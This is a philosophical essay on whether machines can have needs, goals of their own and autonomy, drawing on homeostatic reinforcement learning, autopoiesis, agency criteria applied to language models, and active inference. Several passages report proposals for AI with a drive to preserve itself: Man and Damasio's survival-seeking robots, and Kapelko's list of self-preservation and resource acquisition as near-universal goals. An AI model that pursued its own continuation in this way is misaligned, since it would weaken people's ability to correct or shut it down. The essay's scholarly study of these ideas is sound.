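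The idea of ranking needs comes from the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who proposed five levels in 1943: physiological needs, safety, love and belonging, esteem, and self-actualisation, or becoming what one is capable of being. People don't have to satisfy one level completely before they turn to the next, and most behaviour serves several needs at once. The first four, which Maslow called deficiency needs, weaken as a person satisfies them, whereas self-actualisation is a growth need, which people want more of as they get it.

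Maslow later added needs for knowledge and beauty, and put transcendence, which includes faith and mystical experience, at the top. Montemayor questions whether someone whose highest preference is to go beyond the self can be fully rational, and so treats rational needs as a separate category. Montemayor cares less about the exact order of needs than about how smaller aims nest inside larger ones. For example, a woman may pick tomatoes to make a soup, make the soup for a sick friend, and visit the friend because the friendship is one of the things she lives for.

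The link between needs and intelligence long predates Montemayor. In *Man a Machine* and *Man a Plant*, the eighteenth-century French materialist Julien Offray de La Mettrie described human beings as machines and proposed three laws. The first is that the more needs an organism has, the more means nature gives it to satisfy them. The second is that the fewer needs it has, the easier it is to feed and the less intelligence it has. The third, which follows from these, is that beings without needs have no minds. La Mettrie put plants in this group because they grow in the soil that feeds them, while animals have to search for food. Montemayor, by contrast, credits plants with biological needs, which they meet for themselves. Because La Mettrie was a mechanist, his laws distinguish machines that have needs from machines that don't. They don't rule out a machine with a mind, but they imply that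 it would have to have needs.

### Categorical desires and the need for autonomy

Montemayor adds a need for autonomy itself, drawing on the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between categorical and conditional desires. In Montemayor's version, a craving for pizza is conditional because it matters only as one preference to weigh against others. A categorical desire, such as wanting to care for one's family, is for something a person values unconditionally. Categorical desires make a life worth living, and Williams argued in 1973 that immortality would be undesirable because it would eventually exhaust them.

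A person with categorical desires ranks other aims around those desires and wants to pursue them personally. Montemayor borrows an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which someone wants to reach the top of Everest and an obedient AI takes them there by helicopter. The AI has met the stated goal, but the person wanted to climb the mountain themselves. Montemayor concludes that any genuinely intelligent agent has a categorical need for autonomy.

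That conclusion goes further than the example, which shows that people value doing some things for themselves, but not that every intelligent agent must. The conclusion also depends largely on Montemayor's definition of intelligence as the *autonomous* satisfaction of needs, which already excludes an agent content to let others run its life. And Williams was writing about desires rather than needs. A collector might live for the day she finds a particular stamp and come to no harm if she never does.

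### Turning a need into a reward

Keramati and Gutkin, both neuroscientists, show how to build something like a need into a learning agent. They start from homeostasis, the regulation that keeps an organism's internal conditions, such as temperature and blood sugar, within the narrow range that life allows. Each condition has an ideal value, its set point. Homeostatic reinforcement learning defines "drive" as a function of how far the agent is from its set points, and reward as the fall in drive:

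$$D(H_t) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^{*} - h_{i,t}|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m} \qquad\qquad r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

- H is the agent's internal state at time *t*, made up of N separate quantities.
- h with a star is the set point of one of these quantities, and h without a star is its present value.
- D is the drive, which is zero when every quantity is at its set point.
- *n* and *m* are exponents that determine how steeply the drive rises as the agent moves away from its set points.
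- r is the reward for whatever the agent has just done.

Suppose the greenhouse robot has one need, battery charge, with *n* = 4 and *m* = 2. The drive is then the square root of the deficit to the fourth power, which is the deficit squared. If the battery is six units short, the drive is 36. Adding three units of charge reduces the deficit to three and the drive to 9, which earns a reward of 27. Adding another three reduces the drive from 9 to zero and earns only 9. The same amount of charge therefore earns three times the reward when the battery is lower. Charging past the set point would raise the drive again, so the reward would be negative.

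Keramati and Gutkin require *n* to be greater than *m*, and *m* greater than 1, because the model then reproduces several facts about animals. For example, a strong need makes satisfying other needs less rewarding, as when hunger suppresses sexual behaviour. If the robot has a charge deficit of three and its motor is four units too hot, its drive is the square root of 81 + 256, or about 18.4. A full charge reduces the drive only to 16, so those three units of charge are worth 2.4 instead of 9, and the robot has good reason to cool its motor first. Animals also avoid risk. In the model, with a deficit of six, a certain gain of three units is worth 27, while an even chance of six units or nothing is worth 18 on average.

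The agent learns from these rewards as any other reinforcement learner does. Keramati and Gutkin proved that the behaviour that collects the most reward is also the behaviour that keeps the agent closest to its set points over time, as long as the agent gives less weight to later rewards than to earlier ones. In discrete steps, the reason is a line of algebra:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,t-1} D(H_t)$$

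Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies the weight of a reward for each step of delay. The agent can't change the drive it starts with, D(H₀), so it can increase its total reward only by reducing the drives that follow. Without discounting, it would lose nothing by letting a deficit grow, because correcting the deficit later would earn back exactly the reward lost in the meantime. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to an hour's walk over hills from a drop-off to a pick-up point. If height represents drive, a walker who cares more about the near future will get down into the valley quickly and stay there as long as possible.

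The theory also covers problems that have not arisen yet. In one experiment, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same signal. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared, because the animals had learned to warm themselves when the signal came. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the signal without alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent with a temperature set point learned the same response. A robot built on this principle could learn to charge before a forecast power cut while its battery was still nearly full.

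### Machines with something to lose

Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, neuroscientists at the University of Southern California, wanted machines to have real needs of this sort. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they objected that definitions of intelligence like Legg and Hutter's leave open the question "whose goals?" They answered that an intelligent agent should have its own overarching goal of self-preservation, as living things do.

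Man and Damasio blamed the lack of such a goal partly on how engineers build robots. As Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains, people keep a robot's wires connected, its current steady and its temperature comfortable, so the robot has no reason to monitor its own condition. Its body is also metal, which hardly anything in its surroundings can damage. Man and Damasio proposed soft bodies full of electronic sensors, so that the robot would register a cut in its "skin" as a threat to the parts underneath. Deep learning, which trains networks of many layers to find patterns, would connect these internal signals with outside events. The robot could then work out its own ways of staying intact, and its basic goals and values would be "organically discovered, rather than being extrinsically designed". Man and Damasio had not built such a robot, and its designers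 would have given it the goal of survival before it discovered anything for itself.

Man has since tested part of the idea in simulation. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, trained pairs of agents that each had to maintain an energy level. In the simplest version, only one of the two could reach food, and at each step it could eat the food or pass it to its partner. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the agent with access to food. The first had a drive that depended only on its own energy. The second had the same drive but could also observe its partner's energy. The third could not observe its partner's energy, but its drive included its partner's drive at half weight. The fourth had this shared drive and could also observe its partner's energy.

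Feeders learned to help when they shared their partner's drive. Those that could only see their partner's hunger did not learn to help, and did no better than those that couldn't see it. Yoshida and Man found the same pattern when the feeder had to carry food along a corridor, and in a version of this test where it had to infer its partner's state from outward signs. In that version, pairs survived for about 350 steps when the feeder only knew about its partner's hunger, about 2,100 when it only shared the drive, and between 2,600 and 2,800 when it did both.

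These results support one part of Montemayor's theory. The feeder had all the information it needed to recognise that its partner was starving, but that information became a problem for the feeder only when it affected the feeder's drive. Similarly, a greenhouse robot could keep perfect records of the dying bumblebees and never investigate the deaths. But Yoshida and Man wrote the shared drive into the program, so the agents learned how to help but did not choose to care.

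*Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) describes a more practical design, in which a motivation signal rises as an internal resource runs down. The higher the signal, the more it discourages wasteful behaviour. This is useful for navigation, but the need only changes how the agent does its job.

### Whether a set point is a need

An engineer could use Keramati and Gutkin's formula to give the greenhouse robot a set point of twelve red flowerpots on a shelf. The robot would replace a missing pot as reliably as it recharged its battery, even though a missing pot does it no harm and a flat battery stops it. The formula treats both quantities the same way, so having a set point for something does not make it a need. The robot needs charge because its body cannot run without it, and the set point makes the robot act on that need. A car also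 needs oil, but it has no mechanism that makes it get some.

A set point is weak evidence that a system has needs. *Homeostasis as a foundation for adaptive and emotional artificial intelligence* describes the homeostat, a machine that the early computing pioneer W. Ross Ashby built and presented in *Design for a Brain* (1952). The homeostat restored its own stability after a disturbance by changing its internal settings, but it did not depend on that stability for its power or its parts.

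Yoshida and Man suggest a better test, which they call vulnerability. An agent is vulnerable if its internal state affects its ability to look after that state. In one of their simulations, an agent whose energy fell too low could no longer move, so it could not get food. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, set a higher standard. They point out that events in a simulated world can usually change what an agent has learned but not its senses, its range of actions or its learning algorithm, which lie outside that world. They also require mortality, meaning the agent can enter a state from which it never recovers. Yoshida and Man's agents were vulnerable but not mortal, because an agent that "died" started again in the next round, as is normal in reinforcement learning.

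A need that passes these tests is still an objective in the mathematical sense. Keramati and Gutkin's proof shows this, because their agent maximises discounted reward like any other. But changing the number in the program does not change what the agent needs. If someone lowered the robot's set point for charge to zero, it would stop looking for electricity and soon run out of power, whereas lowering its target for tomatoes to zero would not harm it. Needs therefore give an objective a basis in the agent itself, although a designer may have chosen the body that has those needs, and people disagree about whether goals with such an origin can be the agent's own.

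A bigger limitation of set points is that they don't explain the freedom to choose problems. When every quantity is at its set point, the drive is zero and any change increases it. Homeostatic reinforcement learning therefore models Maslow's deficiency needs but not his growth needs, which get stronger as people satisfy them. Growth needs seem more likely to lead a well-fed person to study bumblebees.

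Christov-Moore and colleagues try to explain how a need to survive could lead to wider interests. They use empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can influence the variety of its future states. A dead agent has no empowerment, and an agent with many options is more likely to survive dangers it can't foresee. An agent that wants to last should therefore learn a great deal about how the world works. The greenhouse robot might study the bees because its pollinating wand could break one day. This is a plausible account of why a creature with simple needs would be curious, but the researchers offer it as a framework and have not tested it. On this account, the robot would also be studying bees as a means to survival, just as it ran the fans as a means to growing tomatoes.

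### Whether more needs mean more intelligence

According to La Mettrie's laws, intelligence increases with the number of needs, and Montemayor writes that an agent with more needs has to be more intelligent. But an agent can need more intelligence without having it. A newborn baby has far more needs than it can handle. An orchid that survives only with certain soils, temperatures and fungi has more needs than a dandelion, but it isn't considered more intelligent.

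The number of needs may matter less than how they conflict. A robot with fifty set points could get by with fifty thermostats if it could correct each one without affecting the others. It needs judgment when the only charging point is in the hottest part of the greenhouse, where recharging risks overheating. Researchers have built such conflicts into agents in different ways. Keramati and Gutkin combine all the deficits into one drive, while *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a design in which a separate sub-agent for each need competes to choose the next action. *Narrow and general intelligence* (Markose, Prescott and colleagues, 2026) summarises work on a simulated agent, modelled on the mammalian brain, that had to keep both warm and hydrated. It balanced the two even when its surroundings made this difficult. The result shows that an agent can handle competing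 needs, but not that the competition made it more intelligent. Yoshida and Man's experiments can't show this either, since each of their agents had only energy to regulate.

Conflict between needs might also produce new goals. *Creating Complex Goals*, a post about a 2025 preprint by M. Muraven, starts with an infant that wants both to stay close to its caregiver and to explore. It can't do both, and whichever need it neglects grows stronger, so it keeps going back and forth. Then it discovers that a smile from across the room is nearly as good as being held. It can now explore while watching the caregiver, and it begins to seek smiles for their own sake. On this model, the wish for good marks or for a place in society develops the same way, through a long series of compromises between a few simple needs that nobody can satisfy permanently.

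Of these proposals, this one comes closest to explaining how an agent with fixed needs could develop goals that nobody gave it. It also avoids the problem with set points, because the needs never stop motivating the agent. However, Muraven's model has not yet produced an artificial agent. The post concedes that the outcome would be hard to predict, though its author hopes a good upbringing would help.

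### Needs without life

If all needs depend on biological ones, an AGI that is not alive has no needs and, by La Mettrie's third law, no mind. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden made a similar argument in 2016, assuming that a mind requires life. She listed nine features usually associated with life, including self-organisation, reproduction and evolution. Eight of them are matters of information processing, so computers could in principle have them. The ninth is metabolism, which a computer can model but not carry out. If life requires metabolism and intelligence requires life, no program will ever be intelligent, however well it performs.

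Montemayor agrees that metabolism and gut reactions are necessary for conscious feeling, so an AI without them would lack human emotional intelligence. But on Montemayor's view, rational and representational needs do not depend on conscious feeling. People make inferences and pick out what is relevant without being aware of it, and a machine could in principle do the same. An AGI that is not alive could therefore have some of the needs that make people intelligent.

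The difficulty comes from Montemayor's own description of representational needs. Agents need an accurate picture of the world *in order to* act successfully, and they must act successfully to satisfy their other needs. A bat has to locate moths accurately because it has to eat. It is unclear what an AGI with no other needs would need accuracy for. It could represent the world to carry out its owner's instructions, as the greenhouse robot does when it maps the tomato plants, but then the need would come from the instructions.

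Montemayor could reply in two ways. First, an AGI might need knowledge for its own sake, as Maslow thought some people do. Someone would still have to explain how lacking knowledge would make the system worse off, and not just leave it further from a target. Second, Montemayor's account already allows that upkeep could play the role for an AI that health plays for an animal. The robot's battery and bearings would then stand in for a metabolism, but the system would have to depend on its own efforts to maintain them, and at present a technician does most of that work.

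## Self-maintenance and the argument that programs cannot have their own goals

A bacterium's enzymes and membrane wear out all the time, and it must rebuild them itself from the food it takes in, or it dies. Some philosophers and biologists have argued that goals originate in this self-maintenance. In their view, because the bacterium has to keep producing itself and may fail, sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, regardless of what anyone else thinks. Several also conclude that no computer program has goals of its own, because no program keeps itself in existence this way.

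### From metabolism to goals

The philosopher Hans Jonas, writing in the 1960s, started from what makes something a single thing. A clock counts as one thing because people have a use for clocks, whereas an organism is one thing regardless of anyone's opinion. Jonas described an organism's identity as "owned by, not loaned to its subject". Matter flows through an organism constantly, so unlike a stone, it continues to exist only because it keeps doing something. Jonas concluded that existing is itself a goal for a living thing. He called its situation "needful freedom", since it has some latitude in how it keeps itself going but can never stop doing so.

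In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave the idea a more exact form, which they called autopoiesis, or self-production. A cell is a network of chemical reactions that makes its own components, including the membrane that holds the reactions together. Varela later used "autonomy" for a more general property that networks of other kinds of processes could also have. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) stress that later work in this tradition extends the original theory and perhaps departs from it.

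In 2005 the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo extended autopoiesis by adding adaptivity, the capacity to register a drift towards the limits of survival and correct it in time. Autopoiesis on its own is all or nothing, since a cell either keeps producing itself or falls apart. It doesn't explain why one surviving cell should be better off than another, or why a cell would move before it was too late.

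The usual example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. *E. coli* swims by rotating its flagella, and it changes how often they reverse direction according to whether the sugar around it is getting more or less concentrated. It registers only this change, and has no map or notion of moving through space. But the bacterium uses the sugar to rebuild the parts it swims with, so a wrong turn leaves it with less to rebuild them from. Writers in this tradition call its condition precarious, meaning that its parts would break down if the whole stopped sustaining them. Yoshida and Man's simulated agents needed energy to move, but nothing they did built or repaired them.

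### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) turned this account into a test in *Defining Agency*. They described an agent as a system that does something by itself according to goals or norms, and derived three conditions from that description.

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, so that no observer has to draw the line.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of some of its exchanges with its surroundings and does not merely undergo them.
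- Normativity: the system regulates those exchanges by a norm that its own organisation generates, so it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

Each condition is necessary, and together they are sufficient. Barandiaran and colleagues tried them on five cases.

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell that benefits from passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes | No |
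| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Asymmetry is the hardest condition to define. An agent need not supply the energy for what it does, because a gliding bird lets the wind carry it. Nor is it enough to measure which side has more influence at each moment, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who slips off it fall in almost the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues instead look for a change in the conditions of the exchange:

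$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E)\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E)\qquad \Delta p=H_T(S),\quad p\in Q$$

Here S is the state of the agent, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetric, since the agent and the environment each change in a way that depends on both. The third is asymmetric, because for some interval T the agent's own state changes *p*, one or more of the conditions in Q. The diver's leg muscles, for example, change the situation from standing on rock to falling, and gravity then pulls the diver down. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller can often choose what to treat as a condition and what to treat as an ordinary variable, so the equations will not settle every case.

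For the other two conditions, they use a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down without the others. The network determines what belongs to it, which gives it individuality, and what it needs to continue, which gives it norms.

Tomczyk points out in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that none of this mentions being alive. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, because the network could consist of patterns of brain activity or of habits. A habit of walking before breakfast lasts only as long as the person keeps walking, and every walk strengthens it. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) give the example of someone who struggles to get a paragraph right because they identify as a philosopher, an identity that exists only through this sort of activity.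 *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces the path from self-maintaining protocells, very simple precursors of cells, to human autonomy. The extension to habits is important for problem selection because a creature whose only norm was survival would have few problems to choose from.

The greenhouse robot meets the asymmetry condition when it opens a vent. It fails the individuality condition, because a factory makes its parts and pruning tomatoes does not renew those parts. It also fails the normativity condition, because its owner set the standard of yield. Barandiaran and colleagues state that a system that only optimises an externally fixed function is not a model of agency.

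### Language models under the three conditions

Barandiaran and Almendros applied the same conditions to large language models such as ChatGPT. They found that the models do not meet the condition of individuality, since people build and maintain them and producing text does nothing to keep them in existence. It is even unclear whether the individual would be the text the model is processing, the fixed series of operations that transforms the text, or the hardware, which would run just as well with some other program.

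On normativity, Barandiaran and Almendros found that nothing a model writes puts it at risk. Engineers define the error that training reduces. A model will often continue after a mistake and identify it only when somebody asks. Its output looks purposeful because it learned from text that people wrote for their own purposes, and further training keeps it within limits that people accept. They therefore describe what it does as purpose-structured and purpose-bounded, but without purpose.

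Language models only partly meet the asymmetry condition. A prompt starts the model, and it keeps no internal state from one exchange to the next. But each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next word, so it partly changes the conditions under which it continues. Memory, planning, tools and other models to work with increase this effect. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a language model is not an autonomous agent but a "library-that-talks".

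Barandiaran and Almendros first published the paper in 2024 and revised it in 2025, and some of their evidence is now out of date. They reported that language model agents planned poorly and scored far below people on tests of agency. In November 2026, METR reported that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. Their remark about unnoticed mistakes is also weaker now, and they acknowledged that developers build planning and self-checking into "reasoning" models. An agent that works through the night, keeps notes and returns to them the next day has much more interactional asymmetry than a chatbot waiting for a question. The notes also let the agent's own activity affect it, which Barandiaran and Almendros said does not happen with the bare model.

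The findings on individuality and normativity would be the same for a much more capable model with the same relation to its own upkeep. The agent's notes influence its later work but do not keep its servers running, and it will run tomorrow whether today's work was good or bad. Whether training could still give a model goals that count as its own is a separate, disputed question, and people who reject the three conditions may answer it differently.

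### Jaeger's argument against algorithms

The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger argues for a stronger conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), that algorithms as such cannot set intrinsic goals, meaning goals that come from within.

1. A general intelligence must be able to set and adjust its own goals.
2. Only a system whose goals arise from its own organisation can do this, and the most basic of those goals is to stay in existence.
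3. A system has that basic goal only if it manufactures itself, so that the structures that keep it going also produce one another.
4. An algorithm does not manufacture itself. People supply its instructions, its data, its target and the computer it runs on, and it does no work to persist.
5. Therefore no algorithm can set its own goals, and no algorithm is a general intelligence.

Jaeger concedes that programs can reproduce the dynamics of self-production. The mathematician John von Neumann showed that self-reproducing patterns can arise on a grid whose squares change according to fixed rules, and some programs rewrite their own rules. Jaeger therefore relies heavily on a difference between living cells and computers. A living cell makes enzymes by reading its genes, and it needs those enzymes to read the genes. The enzymes also have to fold into shape, which they do only in a chemical environment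 that the whole cell maintains. The cell's "software" and "hardware" continually make each other. Engineers keep the two separate in computers so that one machine can run any program. A simulated cell does not make the chips it runs on, and Jaeger thinks an algorithm would have to do something like that to escape the argument. If AGI ever arrives, Jaeger expects it to come from a biological laboratory.

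The argument depends largely on whether physical processes are computations. Some physicists think they all are. Jaeger accepts that, on this view, a program with the right properties would have to be capable of agency. But Jaeger replies that computation is something people do, or build machines to do, and that most of nature does not compute.

The argument has two other weak points. First, Jaeger compares an organism with an algorithm, which anyone can store, erase and reload without harming it. But an algorithm is a set of instructions, like a genome recorded in a database, which does no work to persist either. It would be fairer to compare an organism with a running machine, which uses energy and can break. Second, being storable does not show that a system lacks goals of its own, since laboratories freeze bacteria and revive them years later.

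The other weak point is Jaeger's claim that all organisms, from bacteria to humans, define and pursue their own goals. A bacterium has something at stake when it swims towards sugar, but it did not choose sugar, and it cannot give up staying alive in favour of something else. By Totschnig's standard, it is no closer to full autonomy than the greenhouse robot is. The biological account may explain how anything can matter to a system, but it does not explain how the system chooses among the things that matter. Jaeger also does not show that a program without the bacterium's kind of goal would be unable to revise the goals it had.

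### Uses that nobody can list

Jaeger had earlier published a different argument with the computer scientist Andrea Roli and the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli et al., 2022). They hold that goals, actions and affordances keep producing one another. Affordances are the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings offer an agent, such as a step to climb or a locked door. Someone who notices a new use for a thing may form a new goal, and that goal reveals further uses. A system that could not find new affordances would therefore have difficulty finding new problems.

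Roli and colleagues argue from three premises. The first is that nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, because they depend on the goals and circumstances of whoever is using it. An engine block can drive a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a rack for wine bottles or a tool for cracking coconuts. *The World Is Not a Theorem* (Kauffman and Roli, 2021) defends a version of this premise by arguing that set theory cannot capture affordances. The second premise is that no use follows logically from another. You can't deduce that the block cracks coconuts from the fact that it holds down paper. The third is that an algorithm only makes deductions from a fixed stock of categories and rules, called its ontology, which it can recombine but never add to. Roli and colleagues conclude that algorithms can't discover truly new uses and that AGI is impossible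 as long as AI consists of algorithms.

Roli and colleagues apply this argument to a robot that has to open coconuts and has only an engine block to use. The robot might discover that the block is hard and sharp by bumping into it, but it could not tell that this matters while other results of its random movements do not. If a programmer had already told the robot that sharp, rigid corners break brittle things, it could work out how to use the block, but they say that this would not count as discovering a new use.

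That restriction makes the conclusion too easy to reach. A person who cracks a coconut on an engine block also knew beforehand that hard corners break shells. To distinguish the person from the robot, Roli and colleagues would have to identify something in the person's discovery that could not come from general knowledge and looking at the block.

The lack of a complete list also doesn't mean that a program can't find the items that would be on it. Nobody can list all the whole numbers, but a short program that counts will reach any one of them. Roli and colleagues anticipate this kind of reply. They compare a program's possibilities to Lego bricks, which fit together in endless but predefined ways, and point out that a child with sticky tape and a cutter can go beyond them. This is a good objection to a program that represents the world as a catalogue of bricks, but a weaker one to a program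 that works from camera images and a general model of how solid objects behave. The images have a fixed format, as do the signals from a human retina, but the program can still treat half a brick as just another shape.

*Emergence of Organisms* illustrates affordances with an example that seems to support the critics. Robots sweep a floor that has bumps near the charging sockets. One hits an obstacle and gets a dent that happens to fit the bumps, so it now reaches the sockets faster. Nobody had listed this use of a dent. A robot that learned from how quickly it reached a socket could learn to steer over the bumps, even if its program contained no concept of a dent. But its designer would still have decided that reaching sockets was worthwhile.

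Language models are a larger example of a fixed program that learns behaviour its programmers did not specify. As Barandiaran and Almendros explain, the main stage of training starts with random settings and repeatedly adjusts them to make the correct next word more probable. The trained models can explain jokes, though nobody wrote rules for doing so. Roli and colleagues respond to such examples by saying that surprising behaviour shows only the limits of human foresight, since the program's output still follows from its rules and data. They also say that designers choose the variables and the measure of success. This second reply is right about where the training objective comes from, but it repeats Jaeger's argument about goals and doesn't show that a learning program cannot find new uses for things.

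Roli and colleagues add that an AI's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, and not on the history of its internal organisation. A commenter on the forum post *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* objected that a language model has a lot of this history, in the numerical weights it acquired in training and in the text it has processed so far. The objection seems correct, unless "history" is defined as the history of a self-producing body.

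Later events also count against one of their illustrations, in which they say that no algorithm captures the insight behind a mathematical discovery. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major problem in the theory of computation. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction. A program can evidently do what mathematicians needed insight for, whatever insight is. But the conjecture was an old one, so the proof is not evidence that the program can choose its own problems.

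Arguments that AGI is impossible often prove less than their proponents claim. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, criticises a related argument by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith on these grounds. They hold that nobody can fully model the human brain and nervous system, but Rapaport thinks they show only that this is impossible in practice with current mathematics. Roli and colleagues, by contrast, limit their claim to algorithms and allow that it might not apply to machines built from living cells. *Naturalizing relevance realization* extends their argument from finding uses to recognising what is relevant.

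### Goals without self-production

Functionalists reject the starting point of all these arguments. They define a mental state by how it connects to inputs, outputs and other mental states. On this view, wanting to stay dry is a goal because it leads someone who reads that it will rain to take an umbrella. How the person's cells renew themselves is irrelevant. Barandiaran and Almendros grant that a language model easily qualifies as an agent on this view. They object that the view is too liberal because it cannot distinguish an action, such as reaching for a bicycle, from an event, such as being blown towards it by the wind.

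A functionalist could answer that reaching works through the person's beliefs and aims, while the wind does not. The two sides disagree about what makes a goal the system's own. Functionalists require only that the goal guides the system, whereas Barandiaran and Almendros also require that the system's continued existence as that system depends on how it acts. Functionalism therefore explains how a program can have goals, but leaves open whether a goal that someone else installed is the program's own.

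Another reply accepts the biological standard and tries to meet it in software. In Avida, a simulation of evolution, digital organisms process simulated nutrients for the energy to survive and copy themselves, and some evolve to live off others. Roli and colleagues answer that these organisms do not truly produce themselves and can exploit only what the simulation's designers made exploitable. But they report that other researchers have modelled a closed loop of self-production in a program. The remaining issue is whether such a program has anything to lose if the modelled loop fails.

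A physical machine would avoid that difficulty. Suppose the greenhouse robot sold its tomatoes, paid for its own electricity, and ordered and fitted its own bearings and circuit boards. It would still depend on suppliers, but organisms depend on their surroundings too. If it managed the greenhouse badly, it would cease to exist. It would come much closer to meeting the three conditions, even though it ran an ordinary program, because growing tomatoes would now serve its own upkeep. But it would have no more reason than before to investigate the dying bumblebees. Self-maintenance would give it a goal of its own but no choice of goal. To choose its goals, it would need something more, such as the self-sustaining habits and interests that Barandiaran and colleagues describe.

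### Active inference

Active inference, which builds on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, is an attempt to describe self-maintenance mathematically. An organism can survive only in a narrow range of conditions, so while it is alive it will mostly be in them. The theory describes the organism as having a model of the world that gives these conditions a high probability. The surprise of an observation is the negative natural logarithm of its probability under the model, so less probable observations are more surprising. If a bacterium's model gives a probability of 0.95 to being well fed and 0.05 to starving, the surprise of being well fed is about 0.05 and the surprise of starving is about 3.

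An organism usually can't calculate surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. It can instead reduce a quantity called variational free energy, which is never lower than the surprise:

$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\big) - \ln p(o)$$

- *o* is what the organism observes, and *s* stands for the hidden causes of the observation.
- *q* is the organism's current guess about those causes.
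- *p* is the probability according to its model.
- D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the guess is from the best one that the model allows. It is zero when they are the same.

Perception reduces the first term by improving the guess. For the starving bacterium, even a perfect guess leaves F at 3. To lower F further, the bacterium has to act to change what it observes, and swimming to the sugar brings F down to about 0.05. The principle of minimizing F therefore covers both perception and action.

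A system can also reduce surprise by learning to expect starvation. To prevent this, modellers fix the expectation of being fed as a preference, which then plays the same role as a set point in homeostatic reinforcement learning. Evolution and metabolism account for this preference in a bacterium, but a programmer would usually write it into a machine. A system can therefore follow the mathematics of active inference perfectly and still fail the normativity condition.

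Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, list further objections. Describing a cell as inferring or believing may confuse the mathematical description with what happens inside the cell. The theory also separates an agent from its environment by a statistical boundary called a Markov blanket, which is hard to locate in open systems that constantly exchange matter with their surroundings. Under certain assumptions, active inference is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning, and it can be less efficient in practice. Gardner and Baulin reserve the word "agential" for fully autonomous systems that produce and maintain themselves, and they think only organisms currently qualify.

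*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) uses active inference to measure agency. It defines an agent as something that sustains itself by balancing curiosity about what it predicts badly with empowerment, or control over its future states. An "ideal" agent minimises a weighted sum of a curiosity term, an empowerment term and a term for any other objectives that have formed inside the system. To score a real system, one first finds a reward function that would make its behaviour optimal, then standardises it to remove differences that don't affect behaviour. One then measures the distance between this function and the ideal agent's reward function, with a smaller distance indicating more agency.

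Kapelko has not tried the measure on any system. The definition is supported only by a table that assigns six goals useful to almost any agent, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, to curiosity, empowerment or both, based on judgment. Kapelko also infers that agency is likely to emerge spontaneously when developers train large models, but bases this on general theorems about approximation and optimisation and did not examine a trained model. The formula also needs repair, because the agent is supposed to maximise its empowerment but minimise the sum that includes it. The empowerment term would therefore need a negative weight, which Kapelko does not specify.

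Even a corrected version of the score would omit the most relevant part of the biological account, which is whether the system does anything to keep itself in existence. The score only compares reward functions. If an engineer gave the greenhouse robot bonuses for curiosity and empowerment in the right proportions, it would get a perfect score for agency even though it still depended on a technician to replace its bearings.

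## Attention and the choice of what matters

Even a robot that maintained itself would have to decide what to deal with first. The greenhouse robot can see 400 tomato plants, a dripping pipe, a dead bumblebee and a delivery van. It can prune, spray, mop, drive to its dock or call its owner. Psychologists call the capacity to pick out some of this and ignore the rest "attention". Montemayor puts attention at the centre of intelligence, because picking out what is relevant looks a lot like deciding what is worth working on.

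### The many-many problem

In *Attention as Selection for Action*, Wu imagines a person who can see a football and a basketball and can kick with either leg. The person has four possible actions but can perform only one at a time, and does nothing unless something links one ball to one leg. Wu calls this the many-many problem because the agent has many possible inputs and outputs. A robot that can see ten things and do five things to each has fifty options.

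On this account, attention solves the problem. The agent selects an input and uses it to guide a response. Selection alone is not enough, because a machine that sorts gumballs by size also selects, as does a single neuron that responds to one kind of stimulus. Someone reaching for a glass selects its width at the point where their fingers will close, and ignores its colour. The width guides their hand even though their intention, which is only to reach for that glass, doesn't specify it. Thinking works the same way. To name the capital of Germany, a person has to recall a fact about Germany rather than facts about France.

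Psychologists in the 1950s explained attention as a filter that protects a brain of limited capacity from overload. Wu thinks limited capacity is only part of the reason for attention, because even a person with an unlimited brain couldn't kick two balls with both legs at once. If that is right, a faster computer will not remove an AI's need to select, as long as the AI has one body or produces one series of outputs.

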